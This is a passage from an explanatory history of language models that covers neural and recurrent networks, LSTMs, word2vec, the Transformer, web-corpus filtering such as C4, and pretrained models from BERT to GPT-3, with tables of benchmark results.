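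Their network predicts the next word in three steps. It looks up the vectors of the last few words and joins them into one long list. It multiplies this list by a table of parameters and passes the results through a simple curve, which gives the values of a "hidden layer". It then uses these values to compute a score for every word in the vocabulary, and an operation called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts both the vectors and the other parameters. "Cat" and "dog" end up with similar vectors because this improves the predictions, so training on a sentence about a cat also raises the probability of many sentences about dogs.

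After training on 800,000 words of the Brown corpus, a mixture of the network and a trigram model had a perplexity of 252, compared with 312 for the best n-gram model. On 14 million words of news, the perplexities were 109 and 117. The network also performed better with four preceding words as input than with two, while the n-gram models on the Brown corpus did not.

The drawback was the amount of computation. An n-gram model finds the probability of a word by looking up a few counts, but the network had to score all 18,000 words in its vocabulary. Five passes through the news text took about three weeks on 40 processors. Google's n-gram models of 2007 used more than 100,000 times as much text.

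### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

The network of 2003 still looked at a fixed number of preceding words. Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010), in *Recurrent neural network based language model*, removed this limit with a network that carries a list of numbers, its state, from each word to the next. At each position t, it computes

s(t) = f(U × [w(t), s(t−1)]) and

y(t) = softmax(V × s(t)).

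Here w(t) is the current word and s(t−1) is the state after the previous word. The brackets join the two into one list, U and V are tables of parameters, and f converts each number to a value between 0 and 1. The result y(t) contains a probability for every possible next word. Since each state depends on the one before, information from early in the text can in principle affect any later prediction.

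Adding a recurrent network to a Kneser–Ney model reduced perplexity by 19 percent with 200,000 words of training text, 22 percent with a million and 29 percent with 6.4 million, though the network was also larger in the last case. The improvement from the recurrent network grew with the amount of text, whereas the lead of Kneser–Ney smoothing over Stupid Backoff had shrunk.

A test on recorded meetings allows a rough comparison of method and data. A Kneser–Ney model trained on 5.4 million words of meetings and telephone conversations gave a word error rate of 25.7 percent. An n-gram model trained on more than 1.3 billion words from many sources lowered the rate to 24.5 percent, and a recurrent network trained on only the 5.4 million words lowered it to 24.2 percent. On this task, changing the method reduced errors slightly more than training on about 240 times as much text, although much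 of the extra text was probably less like the speech in meetings. Combining the network with an even larger n-gram model lowered the rate to 23.3 percent, so the gains from method and data partly added up.

Mikolov and colleagues concluded that their results broke the "myth that language modeling is just about counting n-grams" and the belief that only new data could improve it. Yet in their newspaper experiments they used only 6.4 million of the 37 million words available, because the most complex networks already took several weeks to train.

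Plain recurrent networks also have trouble learning connections between distant words. Training has to work backward from an error through all the earlier states. Each step multiplies the correction by another factor, so over many steps it tends to shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had published a remedy in 1997, the long short-term memory or LSTM. It adds a second list of numbers, the cell c, with the rule

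c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × j(t).

At each word, the network computes a "forget gate" f(t) and an "input gate" i(t), both numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate sets how much of the old content stays, and the input gate sets how much of the new content j(t) enters. If the forget gate stays at 0.99, 61 percent of a stored value remains after 50 words. At 0.5, less than a thousandth remains after ten words. Another gate controls how much of the cell affects the prediction. The network carries old content from step to step mostly by multiplying it by a number that can stay close to 1, so the training signal can also travel back over long distances.

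### word2vec: a simpler network for more text

Mikolov later moved to Google and tried a simpler network. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, he and his colleagues set out to learn only the word vectors, since other systems could use these as input. Most of the computation occurred in the hidden layer, so they removed that layer. They expected the simpler models to represent the data less precisely, but to be trainable on far more of it. The resulting software is known as word2vec.

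It offers two models. The continuous bag-of-words model averages the vectors of the four words on either side of a gap and predicts the missing word. The skip-gram model starts from one word and predicts the words around it. The saving in computation follows from the number of parameters that training has to use for each word of text:

with a hidden layer: N × D + N × D × H + H × log₂V

bag-of-words: N × D + D × log₂V

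N is the number of context words, D the length of a vector, H the size of the hidden layer and V the size of the vocabulary. The logarithm appears because both networks find a word by a series of yes-or-no choices, about 20 for a vocabulary of a million, instead of scoring every word. With that vocabulary, ten context words and vectors of 100 numbers, the network with a hidden layer of 500 units uses about 511,000 parameters per word of text, and the bag-of-words model uses about 3,000.

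The vectors were tested on nearly 20,000 analogies. Subtracting the vector for "big" from the vector for "biggest" and adding the vector for "small" should give a point closest to "smallest". Other analogies tested facts, such as which country a capital belongs to. Trained on six billion words of Google News, a network with a hidden layer and vectors of 100 numbers answered 50.8 percent correctly after 14 days on 180 processor cores. The skip-gram model, with vectors of 1,000 numbers, reached 65.6 percent after two and a half days on 125 cores. Training the older network with vectors of that length would have taken too much time.

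Low computing requirements only partly explained skip-gram's success. This simpler method also produced much better word vectors. With the same 320 million words and vectors of the same length, it answered 55 percent of the factual questions and 59 percent of the grammatical ones correctly, compared with 9 and 36 percent for an earlier recurrent network that had trained for eight weeks on one processor. But skip-gram was worse at using a whole sentence, scoring 48.0 percent on a task that required choosing the missing word, compared with 55.4 percent for recurrent networks.

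Mikolov and colleagues also varied the length of the vectors and the amount of text separately, and their results show the kind of interaction that makes credit hard to divide. The figures below are the percentages of questions about common words that the bag-of-words model answered correctly.

| | 24 million words | 783 million words |
|---|---|---|
| 50 numbers per word | 13.4 | 23.2 |
| 600 numbers per word | 24.0 | 50.4 |

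Longer vectors alone added 10.6 points and more text alone added 9.8, but both together added 37. The computation needed for training also grows roughly in proportion to vector length and to the amount of text. New text helped more than repeated text. A skip-gram model that read 1.6 billion words once did slightly better than one that read half as many words three times, and it trained in two days instead of three.

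The public version of word2vec could process billions of words an hour on a single machine, and the group released vectors trained on more than 100 billion words. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, sped up training further by skipping many occurrences of very common words. They also noted that all such vectors ignore word order and cannot represent idioms. For example, the vectors for "Air" and "Canada" cannot be combined to give the meaning of "Air Canada".

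### Larger LSTMs on graphics processors

Google had trained its word vectors on ordinary processors, which are good at long sequences of varied instructions. Neural networks mainly need many multiplications and additions that don't depend on one another. Graphics processing units, or GPUs, do such work much faster, because manufacturers designed them to compute many parts of an image at once for video games and films. Researchers began to use them for neural networks in the 2000s. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) compares two image recognition projects. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later, another group solved the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

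In language modeling, Williams, Prasad and colleagues (2015) trained what were then the largest known recurrent models on GPUs. These models reached much lower perplexities than n-gram models but took more computation to train. Researchers could compare such results on the benchmark from *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013), in which a recurrent network had already obtained the best scores.

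Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, then trained LSTMs of many sizes on the same text.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Kneser–Ney, sequences of up to five words | 1.76 | 67.6 |
| Best earlier model, a recurrent network with n-gram features | 20 | 51.3 |
| LSTM with 512 units | 0.82 | 54.1 |
| LSTM with 2,048 units | 0.83 | 43.7 |
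| LSTM with 8,192 units, no dropout | 3.3 | 37.9 |
| LSTM with 8,192 units and dropout | 3.3 | 32.2 |
| Two-layer LSTM that reads the spelling of words | 1.04 | 30.0 |

Every model was trained on the same billion words, so none of the fall in perplexity from 67.6 to 30.0 came from additional text. Methods account for part of it. Replacing the LSTM with a plain recurrent network of similar size raised perplexity by about 5 points. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network relies less on memorized details, lowered it by almost 6. Jozefowicz and colleagues also stressed that "size matters". Going from 512 to 2,048 units lowered perplexity by more than 10 points, and the best models were the largest that fit in a GPU's memory. In 2017, a group at Baidu led by Joel Hestness measured such effects of scale systematically.

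The team used 32 GPUs. The 2,048-unit LSTM beat the old record after two hours, and the best results took three weeks. Those results also required another improvement in method. The vocabulary had 793,471 words, and scoring all of them at every training step would have been far too slow, so the team compared the correct word with only 8,192 randomly drawn ones. This cut the arithmetic in that part of the network about a hundredfold.

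Earlier neural models had usually needed to be combined with an n-gram model to get the best results. Averaging ten of the new LSTMs gave a perplexity of 26.1, and adding the Kneser–Ney model lowered it only slightly, to 25.1. The LSTM's advantage was greatest on rare words, where counts are least reliable.

### How the Transformer works

GPUs are not ideally suited to recurrent networks, which must process the words of each sentence in order. To compute the state at the hundredth word, a program needs the state at the ninety-ninth, which depends on the one before. The program can process many sentences in parallel, but memory limits how many long sentences fit on the chip at once.

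*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, a network without this dependence. It built on attention, a mechanism that earlier translation systems had added to recurrent networks. Uszkoreit (2017), one of the inventors, explains the Transformer in a blog post, *Transformer*, using the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". To tell that "bank" means a riverbank, a recurrent network has to carry "bank" through each word up to "river", while the Transformer compares the two words directly.

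Each layer works as follows:

1. The layer receives one vector for every token. In the first layer, these include numbers that encode each token's position, since the rest of the calculation ignores order.
2. It multiplies each vector by three tables of parameters to get three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value.
3. For each token, it multiplies the query with the key of every token, number by number, and adds up the products. This gives one score per pair of tokens.
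4. It divides the scores by a constant and applies softmax, which turns them into weights that add up to one.
5. It adds up the values of all the tokens, each multiplied by its weight. The result is a new vector for the token that takes the relevant context into account.
6. A small ordinary network then processes each new vector separately.

In a single formula, steps 3 to 5 are

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) × V,

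where Q, K and V are tables containing the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of a key. Suppose that for "bank" the scores after division are 3 for "river", 1 for "crossing" and 0 for "arrived", leaving out the other words. Softmax gives them weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the new vector for "bank" consists mostly of information from "river". The Transformer runs eight or more such comparisons side by side in each layer, with different parameters, and stacks six layers to read the original sentence and another six to write the translation.

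In these steps, the calculation for one token does not have to wait for the result of another. The complete text is known during training, so a GPU can calculate all the queries, keys and scores in a few large matrix multiplications. When the network is learning to predict the next token, the program sets the weights of all later tokens to zero, so that every position can serve as a training example at once without revealing the answer. The number of consecutive steps in a layer stays the same however long the text is, whereas in an LSTM it grows with every token. A Transformer still writes new text one token at a time, since each token depends on those before it.

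Attention compares every pair of tokens, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. For n tokens and vectors of length d, an attention layer takes on the order of n² × d operations and a recurrent layer n × d². With vectors of 512 numbers, attention needs about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer for a sentence of 50 tokens, but about ten times as many for a text of 5,000.

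Vaswani and colleagues trained two versions of the Transformer on one machine with eight GPUs, the smaller for 12 hours and the larger for three and a half days. The table compares their BLEU scores and estimated training operations with those of earlier systems. GNMT was Google's recurrent system, and ConvS2S used convolutions, which combine neighboring words. MoE activated only part of its network for each input.

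| System | English–German BLEU | Operations | English–French BLEU | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| MoE | 26.0 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40.6 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Several ConvS2S networks combined | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.3 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Smaller Transformer | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Larger Transformer | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

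For German, the larger Transformer scored 3.8 points higher than GNMT with the same estimated number of operations. The smaller one beat every earlier system with a third as many operations as the one that used the fewest. For French, which had eight times as many sentence pairs for training, the smaller Transformer scored lower than the older systems, and only the larger one set a record. All these systems were trained on the same public collections of translated sentences, so the gains did not come from new data.

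### A better method or a better fit to the hardware?

Vaswani and colleagues estimated the number of operations used in training by multiplying the training time by the number of GPUs and an assumed speed for each type of GPU. If a recurrent network leaves part of a GPU idle until the previous state has been computed, the estimate includes operations that never took place. The Transformer's lower estimate may therefore reflect less arithmetic, less idle time or both.

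The Transformer's inventors designed it for the chips they had. They considered another way of scoring pairs of words but chose multiplication, partly because software for multiplying matrices was already extremely fast. Uszkoreit described the Transformer as a much better fit for modern hardware and reported that it trained up to ten times faster. The design also links any two words in a single step, which should make connections between distant words easier to learn, whatever the chip.

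Hooker argues that research ideas have often won because they suited the available hardware and software rather than because they were better than the alternatives, which she calls a "hardware lottery". Neural networks are the main example. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors handled the matrix multiplications badly. Much of the specialized hardware of the time suited programs that worked with logical rules, and the few chips made for neural networks had too small a market to survive. Deep networks became practical only with GPUs, whose development had been funded by sales to gamers.

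Hooker expects specialized chips to strengthen such effects. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognizing images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and on Google's TPUs, chips made for neural networks. Developing a new chip takes two to three years and costs $30–80 million, so manufacturers build for methods that already have customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to the Transformer, which suits today's chips, and warns that other approaches to generating text may lose out even if they would be better in the long run.

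The argument is hard to test because, as Hooker concedes, we rarely know how a rejected idea would have done on different hardware. There is some evidence from language models. Bengio and colleagues' network beat n-gram models on the same text in 2003, without GPUs. The idea's merit was visible early, and hardware mainly determined when researchers could apply it to large corpora. *ParaRNN* (2025) comes close to showing how the LSTM would have done if it had suited parallel hardware. It describes a way to train variants of the LSTM and a related recurrent network in parallel, with up to seven billion parameters. At about 400 million parameters, the LSTM variant had a perplexity of 18.4, compared with 17.0 for a Transformer, but did slightly better on some tests of common sense. The recurrent networks remained competitive across the sizes tested.

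This suggests that a good part of the LSTM's disadvantage came from training one step at a time on chips built for parallel work. Some difference in efficiency probably remains, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's lead grows with training compute. The Transformer was an advance in method, but much of its value came from letting researchers use GPUs more fully, and it would have been a much smaller advance on a machine that performed one operation at a time.

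### Old LSTMs with better settings

That same summer, *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) cast doubt on many smaller advances. New recurrent designs had been setting records on standard tests almost continuously. But results also depend on hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, such as the size of each adjustment and the strength of dropout. Researchers who propose a new design tend to tune it carefully and compare it with older results from models that were tuned less.

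Melis, Dyer and Blunsom likewise compared the LSTM of 1997 with two designs from 2016, the recurrent highway network and NAS, a design found by an automated search through thousands of candidates. They held the number of parameters equal and used a program to search for the best hyperparameters for each design, which took about 1,500 training runs for one of the LSTMs. The table shows perplexities for models with about 24 million parameters on two small corpora, Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. The published LSTM score is for a slightly larger model.

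| Design | Penn Treebank, as published | Penn Treebank, tuned | WikiText-2, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The LSTM ranked last in the published figures but first when all the models were tuned equally. Even an LSTM with 10 million parameters beat the published scores of the newer designs. On a third corpus, which the models predicted letter by letter, the LSTM and the highway network performed almost equally. Melis and colleagues couldn't rule out that their setup favored LSTMs, but another group independently reached a perplexity of 57.3 on Penn Treebank with a well-tuned LSTM. Melis and colleagues also found that retraining a model with different random starting values changed its perplexity on that corpus by about 0.4, and concluded that only differences of about 1.0 or more were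 reliable.

A published gain of a few points is weak evidence for a new architecture, because part of it may come from extra tuning, which depends largely on computing power. Still, methods other than architecture had clearly improved, while the LSTM cell itself had hardly changed in twenty years. In 2014, an LSTM with 24 million parameters scored 78.4 on Penn Treebank, 20 points worse than the tuned version of 2017. In Melis and colleagues' tests, using the same word vectors for input and output improved the score by about 5 points, and a better form of dropout improved it by about 6.

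Large gains are less likely to be products of careless comparison. Melis and colleagues acknowledged that the step from n-gram models to neural networks was big enough to show up even in careless comparisons. The Transformer's results are less secure than that, but more secure than small gains. Vaswani and colleagues compared them with other teams' published scores and didn't retune the rival systems. In their own tests, switching off dropout lowered the smaller Transformer's score by 1.2 BLEU points, more than half of the larger one's lead over the best earlier system for German.

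## Pretraining on web text, 2018–2020

### From word vectors to pretrained networks

Word vectors let other systems benefit a little from unlabeled text. A team working on question answering could start from word2vec's vectors, but it still designed a network for that one task and trained nearly all of it on labeled examples. Each word also had only one vector, so "bank" had the same one in a sentence about rivers as in a sentence about loans.

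*Deep contextualized word representations* (2018) introduced ELMo, a language model that computes a separate vector for each occurrence of a word. ELMo uses two two-layer LSTMs, one reading from left to right and the other from right to left (*Generalized Optimal Linear Orders*, 2021). They were trained on the One Billion Word Benchmark, which contains about 30 million sentences. Adding ELMo's vectors to existing systems improved on the best previous results in every task its developers tried, reducing errors by up to 20 percent.

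Each of those systems still had its own design. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) recounts that the next step was to drop the separate designs and fine-tune a pretrained language model, which means continuing to train it on labeled examples of one task. OpenAI did this in 2018 with GPT, a Transformer of about 100 million parameters that had learned to predict the next token. Later that year, *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) applied the same method to a Transformer that had learned to fill in gaps in text.

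BERT is trained to predict a random 15 percent of the tokens in a text. The training program replaces most of these with a marker, replaces some with random tokens and leaves a few unchanged. To fill the gap in "The dog ___ the ball", BERT can use the words on both sides, whereas GPT could use only "The dog". As a result, BERT isn't suited to writing text. Devlin and colleagues adapted it to each new task by adding a single output layer and fine-tuning the model. BERT set records on eleven tasks. On GLUE, a collection of tests such as judging whether two sentences mean the same, it scored 80.5 percent, 7.7 points above the previous best.

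Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, measured the contribution of pretraining by training the same network with and without it. SQuAD consists of questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, and SuperGLUE is a harder successor to GLUE. The translation scores are in BLEU.

| Test | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
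|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 66.2 | 83.3 |
| SQuAD | 50.3 | 80.9 |
| SuperGLUE | 53.0 | 71.4 |
| English–Romanian translation | 24.0 | 27.7 |
| English–French translation | 39.8 | 39.8 |

Pretraining helped greatly on tasks with few labeled examples but made no difference for English–French translation, which already had a very large collection of translated sentences. When Raffel and colleagues pretrained the network on a mixture of all their labeled datasets instead of unlabeled text, it translated about as well but did worse on SuperGLUE, scoring 65.4.

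Halevy, Norvig and Pereira had credited the success of translation and speech recognition to a large supply of ready-made examples, which most language tasks lack. Pretraining reduced the number of labeled examples these tasks needed to a few thousand, because a network could learn most of what it needed from ordinary text. Almost any web page therefore became useful training material for almost any language task.

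### How a web crawl becomes training text

BERT learned from 16 gigabytes of text from English Wikipedia and a collection of ebooks. OpenAI trained GPT-2, the successor to GPT, on text from the wider web. Its developers wanted as large and varied a corpus as possible because it would contain natural demonstrations of many tasks, they explain in a passage quoted in service-science.info's *Annotated Bibliography Item*. For instance, people often write "TL;DR" ("too long, didn't read") before a summary, so a model that predicts web text well has to learn something about summarizing.

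Selecting good pages by hand would have cost too much, so OpenAI relied on the users of Reddit, where people share links and vote on them. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, OpenAI collected the links from Reddit posts up to December 2017 with a score of at least 3, removed duplicates and Wikipedia pages, and cleaned the rest. The resulting corpus, WebText, held about 40 gigabytes.

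Common Crawl's web snapshots are much larger. The project also offers the text of the pages with the formatting code removed, about 20 terabytes of it each month in 2019. Most of this isn't usable prose. Raffel and colleagues found that it consisted largely of gibberish, menus, error messages and duplicated passages. They made their own corpus, C4, from the text of April 2019 with a set of simple rules:

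- Keep only pages that a language detector rates as English with at least 99 percent probability.
- Keep only lines that end in a punctuation mark and have at least three words, and drop pages with fewer than five sentences.
- Drop lines that mention JavaScript, since most are warnings to switch it on, and pages with the dummy text "lorem ipsum".
- Drop pages that contain a curly bracket, which is common in program code and rare in prose.
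- Drop pages that contain any word from a list of obscene words.
- Where the same three sentences occur more than once, keep one copy.

The English pages came to 6.1 terabytes, and the other rules cut this to 745 gigabytes, less than 4 percent of the month's text. The rules are crude. For example, the obscenity rule removes a whole page for a single word, whatever the page is about.

OpenAI filtered the crawl differently for GPT-3 (2020). Brown and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish WebText, Wikipedia and books from raw crawl pages, and used it to score every document between 0 and 1. They kept a document if a random number exceeded one minus its score. With their settings, a document scoring 0.9 had about a 42 percent chance of being kept, and one scoring 0.5 had less than a 3 percent chance. This randomness let in some text unlike the reference collections. They also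 removed documents that largely duplicated others. These steps reduced the crawl data from 2016 to 2019 from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, a little more than 1 percent of its original size.

| Corpus | Year | Source | Size | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's corpus | 2018 | English Wikipedia, ebooks | 16 GB | Choice of sources |
| WebText, for GPT-2 | 2019 | Pages linked on Reddit | 40 GB | Readers' votes; duplicates and Wikipedia removed |
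| C4, for T5 | 2019 | One month of Common Crawl | 745 GB | Rules for lines and pages; duplicates removed |
| GPT-3's mixture | 2020 | Common Crawl from 2016 to 2019, a larger WebText, books, Wikipedia | 570 GB of crawl text; about 500 billion tokens in all | Classifier; near-duplicates removed |

GPT-3's training used some parts of its data mixture more often than others. Over 300 billion tokens, it went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and the expanded WebText dataset 2.9 times, but covered less than half of the filtered crawl. Brown and colleagues accepted some repetition in exchange for better text. Today's corpora are much larger. Llama 3.1 405B, which is more than two years old, was trained on about 30 times as many tokens as GPT-3's whole mixture contains.

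### BERT with a new recipe, more text and longer training

After BERT's success, a series of rivals changed its objective, and usually also its corpus and the length of training. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept BERT's architecture and gap-filling task and changed the rest in stages. It first hid different tokens each time the network processed a passage, dropped a second task in which BERT predicted whether two passages belonged together, used a larger vocabulary, and adjusted the parameters after every 8,000 sequences instead of every 256. It then added news, stories and pages linked on Reddit to BERT's corpus, and finally trained for longer.

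The scores below are percentages. SQuAD 2.0 tests whether a model can answer questions about a paragraph, MNLI whether it can judge if one sentence follows from another, and SST-2 whether it can tell positive from negative opinions. A sequence is a passage of up to 512 tokens.

| Stage | Text | Sequences processed | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, large version | 16 GB | 0.26 billion | 81.8 | 86.6 | 93.7 |
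| New recipe | 16 GB | 0.8 billion | 87.3 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| More text | 160 GB | 0.8 billion | 87.7 | 89.3 | 95.6 |
| Three times the training | 160 GB | 2.4 billion | 88.7 | 90.0 | 96.1 |
| Five times the training | 160 GB | 4.0 billion | 89.4 | 90.2 | 96.4 |

Of the 7.6-point improvement on SQuAD 2.0, 5.5 points came with the new recipe and only 0.4 with ten times as much text. Part of the 5.5 points comes from additional compute, because the network trained with the new recipe processed about three times as many sequences as BERT had. These were longer on average too, since BERT's developers had used shortened sequences for most of training. When Liu and colleagues tested the changes one by one on a smaller network, with the amount of training fixed, most of them made a difference of less than a point. Hiding different tokens each time, for instance, raised the SQuAD 2.0 score from 78.3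 to 78.7.

The small gain from more text also needs careful interpretation. BERT had gone through its corpus about 40 times, so the first RoBERTa network must have gone through the same text about 125 times, and the next one through the larger corpus about a dozen times. Both RoBERTa networks processed the same number of sequences, so the experiment compares fresh text with repeated text. It doesn't show what would have happened if the long training had used only 16 gigabytes. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that the larger corpus was also more varied, and that they hadn't separated the effects of size and variety.

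Liu and colleagues took their results as a reason to doubt recent advances in method, and asked whether objectives and architectures mattered as much as "mundane details like dataset size and training time". XLNet, a rival from the same year with a different objective, had beaten BERT by a wide margin, yet RoBERTa matched or exceeded XLNet with BERT's old objective. Melis and colleagues had raised a similar doubt about recurrent networks. However, RoBERTa doesn't show that the two objectives are equally good. With BERT's small corpus and number of sequences, XLNet reached 87.8 on SQuAD 2.0, slightly more than RoBERTa scored with three times as many sequences. The final RoBERTa processed about four times as many sequences as the best XLNet.

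### One change at a time

Raffel and colleagues made a much broader comparison at Google. They turned every task into reading text and writing text, so that they could use the same network and procedure for all of them. For translation, for example, they gave the network "translate English to German: That is good." and trained it to write "Das ist gut."

Their baseline was a Transformer with 220 million parameters, half of which read the input while the other half wrote the output. They trained it to fill in gaps in 34 billion tokens of C4, then fine-tuned it on each task. They changed one aspect of this setup at a time. When they retrained the baseline ten times, scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 points, so most of the differences below are too large to be accidental.

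| Version | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 83.3 | 80.9 | 71.4 |
| Objective: continue a passage | 80.7 | 78.0 | 65.3 |
| Objective: put shuffled tokens in order | 73.2 | 67.6 | 58.5 |
| Architecture: a single network that reads only from left to right | 74.7 | 61.1 | 55.0 |
| Corpus: English crawl text without the other C4 rules, 6.1 TB | 81.5 | 78.8 | 68.0 |
| Corpus: pages linked on Reddit, 17 GB | 84.0 | 81.4 | 71.4 |
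| Corpus: Wikipedia and ebooks, 20 GB | 83.7 | 82.1 | 73.2 |
| Repetition: 537 million tokens, 64 times | 82.9 | 81.0 | 72.0 |
| Repetition: 134 million tokens, 256 times | 82.6 | 79.8 | 70.0 |
| Repetition: 8 million tokens, 4,096 times | 76.3 | 70.9 | 59.3 |
| Four times the compute: longer training | 85.3 | 82.5 | 74.7 |
| Four times the compute: twice the size, twice the training | 86.2 | 84.2 | 77.2 |
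| Four times the compute: four times the size | 85.9 | 83.9 | 78.0 |
| Four times the compute: four networks combined | 84.8 | 83.1 | 71.7 |

Filling in gaps clearly beat the other objectives, but its many variants performed about equally well. Raffel and colleagues advised choosing among them by how much computation they required, and expected little from further variations. The left-to-right architecture, which GPT used, did very badly. It had half as many parameters as the baseline, though it needed about as much computation, and it had to process each word of the question without access to the words after it. OpenAI nevertheless kept this design for GPT-3. The ranking of small networks after fine-tuning poorly predicted what the design could do at a much larger size and without fine-tuning.

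Cleaning the crawl improved the score on every test, although it removed almost 90 percent of the English text. The small, selective corpora matched or outperformed C4 on several tests, mainly because they suited particular tasks. Adding ebooks to Wikipedia helped most on MultiRC, a reading test that draws heavily on fiction. The network answered 51 percent of its questions completely correctly after training on Wikipedia and ebooks, compared with 26 percent after training on C4.

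Small corpora have to be repeated sooner, though. Repeating text 64 times did little harm, repeating it 256 times lowered scores by about a point, and beyond that the network increasingly memorized the text and performed much worse. RoBERTa's 125 passes over BERT's corpus fall between 64 and 256, which may explain why ten times as much text made so little difference. Raffel and colleagues trained their final models on about a trillion tokens. They would have had to repeat the selective corpora hundreds of times, so they chose C4 even though it had not scored best.

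With four times the compute, making the network larger usually helped more than only training it for longer. C4 was large enough that no text had to be repeated, so longer training also meant more data, and the comparison is partly between network size and amount of data. Combining four separately trained networks worked best for some translation tasks but hardly helped on SuperGLUE.

In a last experiment, Raffel and colleagues separated the effect of more pretraining from that of their other changes. Training the baseline on a trillion tokens, about 32 times as many as before, raised its SuperGLUE score from 71.4 to 73.9. Adding the other changes, such as hiding longer stretches of text and mixing labeled tasks into pretraining, raised it further to 75.6. On SQuAD, the two steps added 2.1 and 2.4 points. At this model size, their better methods improved scores about as much as a 32-fold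 increase in pretraining.

Increasing the model's size improved results far more. With the same recipe, known as T5, a model with 220 million parameters scored 76.2 on the official SuperGLUE test, and one with 11 billion scored 88.9. The previous record was RoBERTa's 84.6, and people scored 89.8. The larger model needed about 50 times as much training compute. Raffel and colleagues called its size the most important ingredient of their best results but concluded that size was not the only reason for T5's success. T5 set records on 18 of 24 tasks but on none of the translation tasks, where the leading systems used more elaborate ways of creating extra training data.

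### GPT-3 and learning from a few examples

All these models still needed labeled examples for each task. Radford, Wu and colleagues had tried to do without them in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. Given a document and questions about it, GPT-2 scored 55 on the reading test CoQA, which matched or beat three of four earlier systems without using the test's 127,000 training examples. But by 2020 the best fine-tuned systems were more than 35 points ahead on CoQA, and GPT-2 got only 4 percent of the questions right on a test of general knowledge.

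Brown and colleagues tried the approach with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2 and 17 billion for the largest comparable model before it. In their few-shot setting, the input contains solved examples of a task, usually 10 to 100, followed by a new case. Sometimes it also includes a description of the task. The model continues the text, and none of its parameters change. The researchers trained eight models of different sizes on 300 billion tokens each. The table gives the models' average SuperGLUE scores with no examples and with 32 per task, and the percentage of two-digit additions they got right with 50 examples.

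| Parameters | Training operations | SuperGLUE, no examples | SuperGLUE, 32 examples | Two-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 40.6 | 50.2 | 2.0 |
| 350 million | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 47.4 | 56.2 | 4.1 |
| 760 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 46.8 | 56.8 | 3.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 49.6 | 60.0 | 4.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 50.1 | 64.3 | 8.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 52.3 | 63.6 | 11.9 |
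| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 54.4 | 66.9 | 55.5 |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 58.2 | 73.2 | 100.0 |

GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to outperform a large BERT model fine-tuned on 125,000 examples. It still scored far below the best fine-tuned model on the official test, with 71.8 against 89.0. GPT-3 was also weak at comparing two sentences, and did no better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in both.

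The trend across model sizes changed many researchers' minds. Earlier in 2020, other researchers had argued that ever larger hardware and corpora were not the way forward, because doubling the size of the best model had added only 1.5 points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. GPT-3 scored 86.4 percent when given examples in its prompt, 18 points above the previous record. The examples helped only large models, lowering the smallest model's score by almost 20 points and raising GPT-3's by 10. Researchers who had tried the method only on small models would have concluded that it was harmful.

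Training on so much of the web made such scores harder to trust, because the web also contains many of the tests. Brown and colleagues tried to remove overlapping passages from the training text, but a programming error left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. They therefore compared GPT-3's score on each full test with its score on only the questions that had no overlap. The LAMBADA score barely changed. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, the score fell from 82.3 to 79.3. The overlap inflated a few results but can't explain the overall trend.

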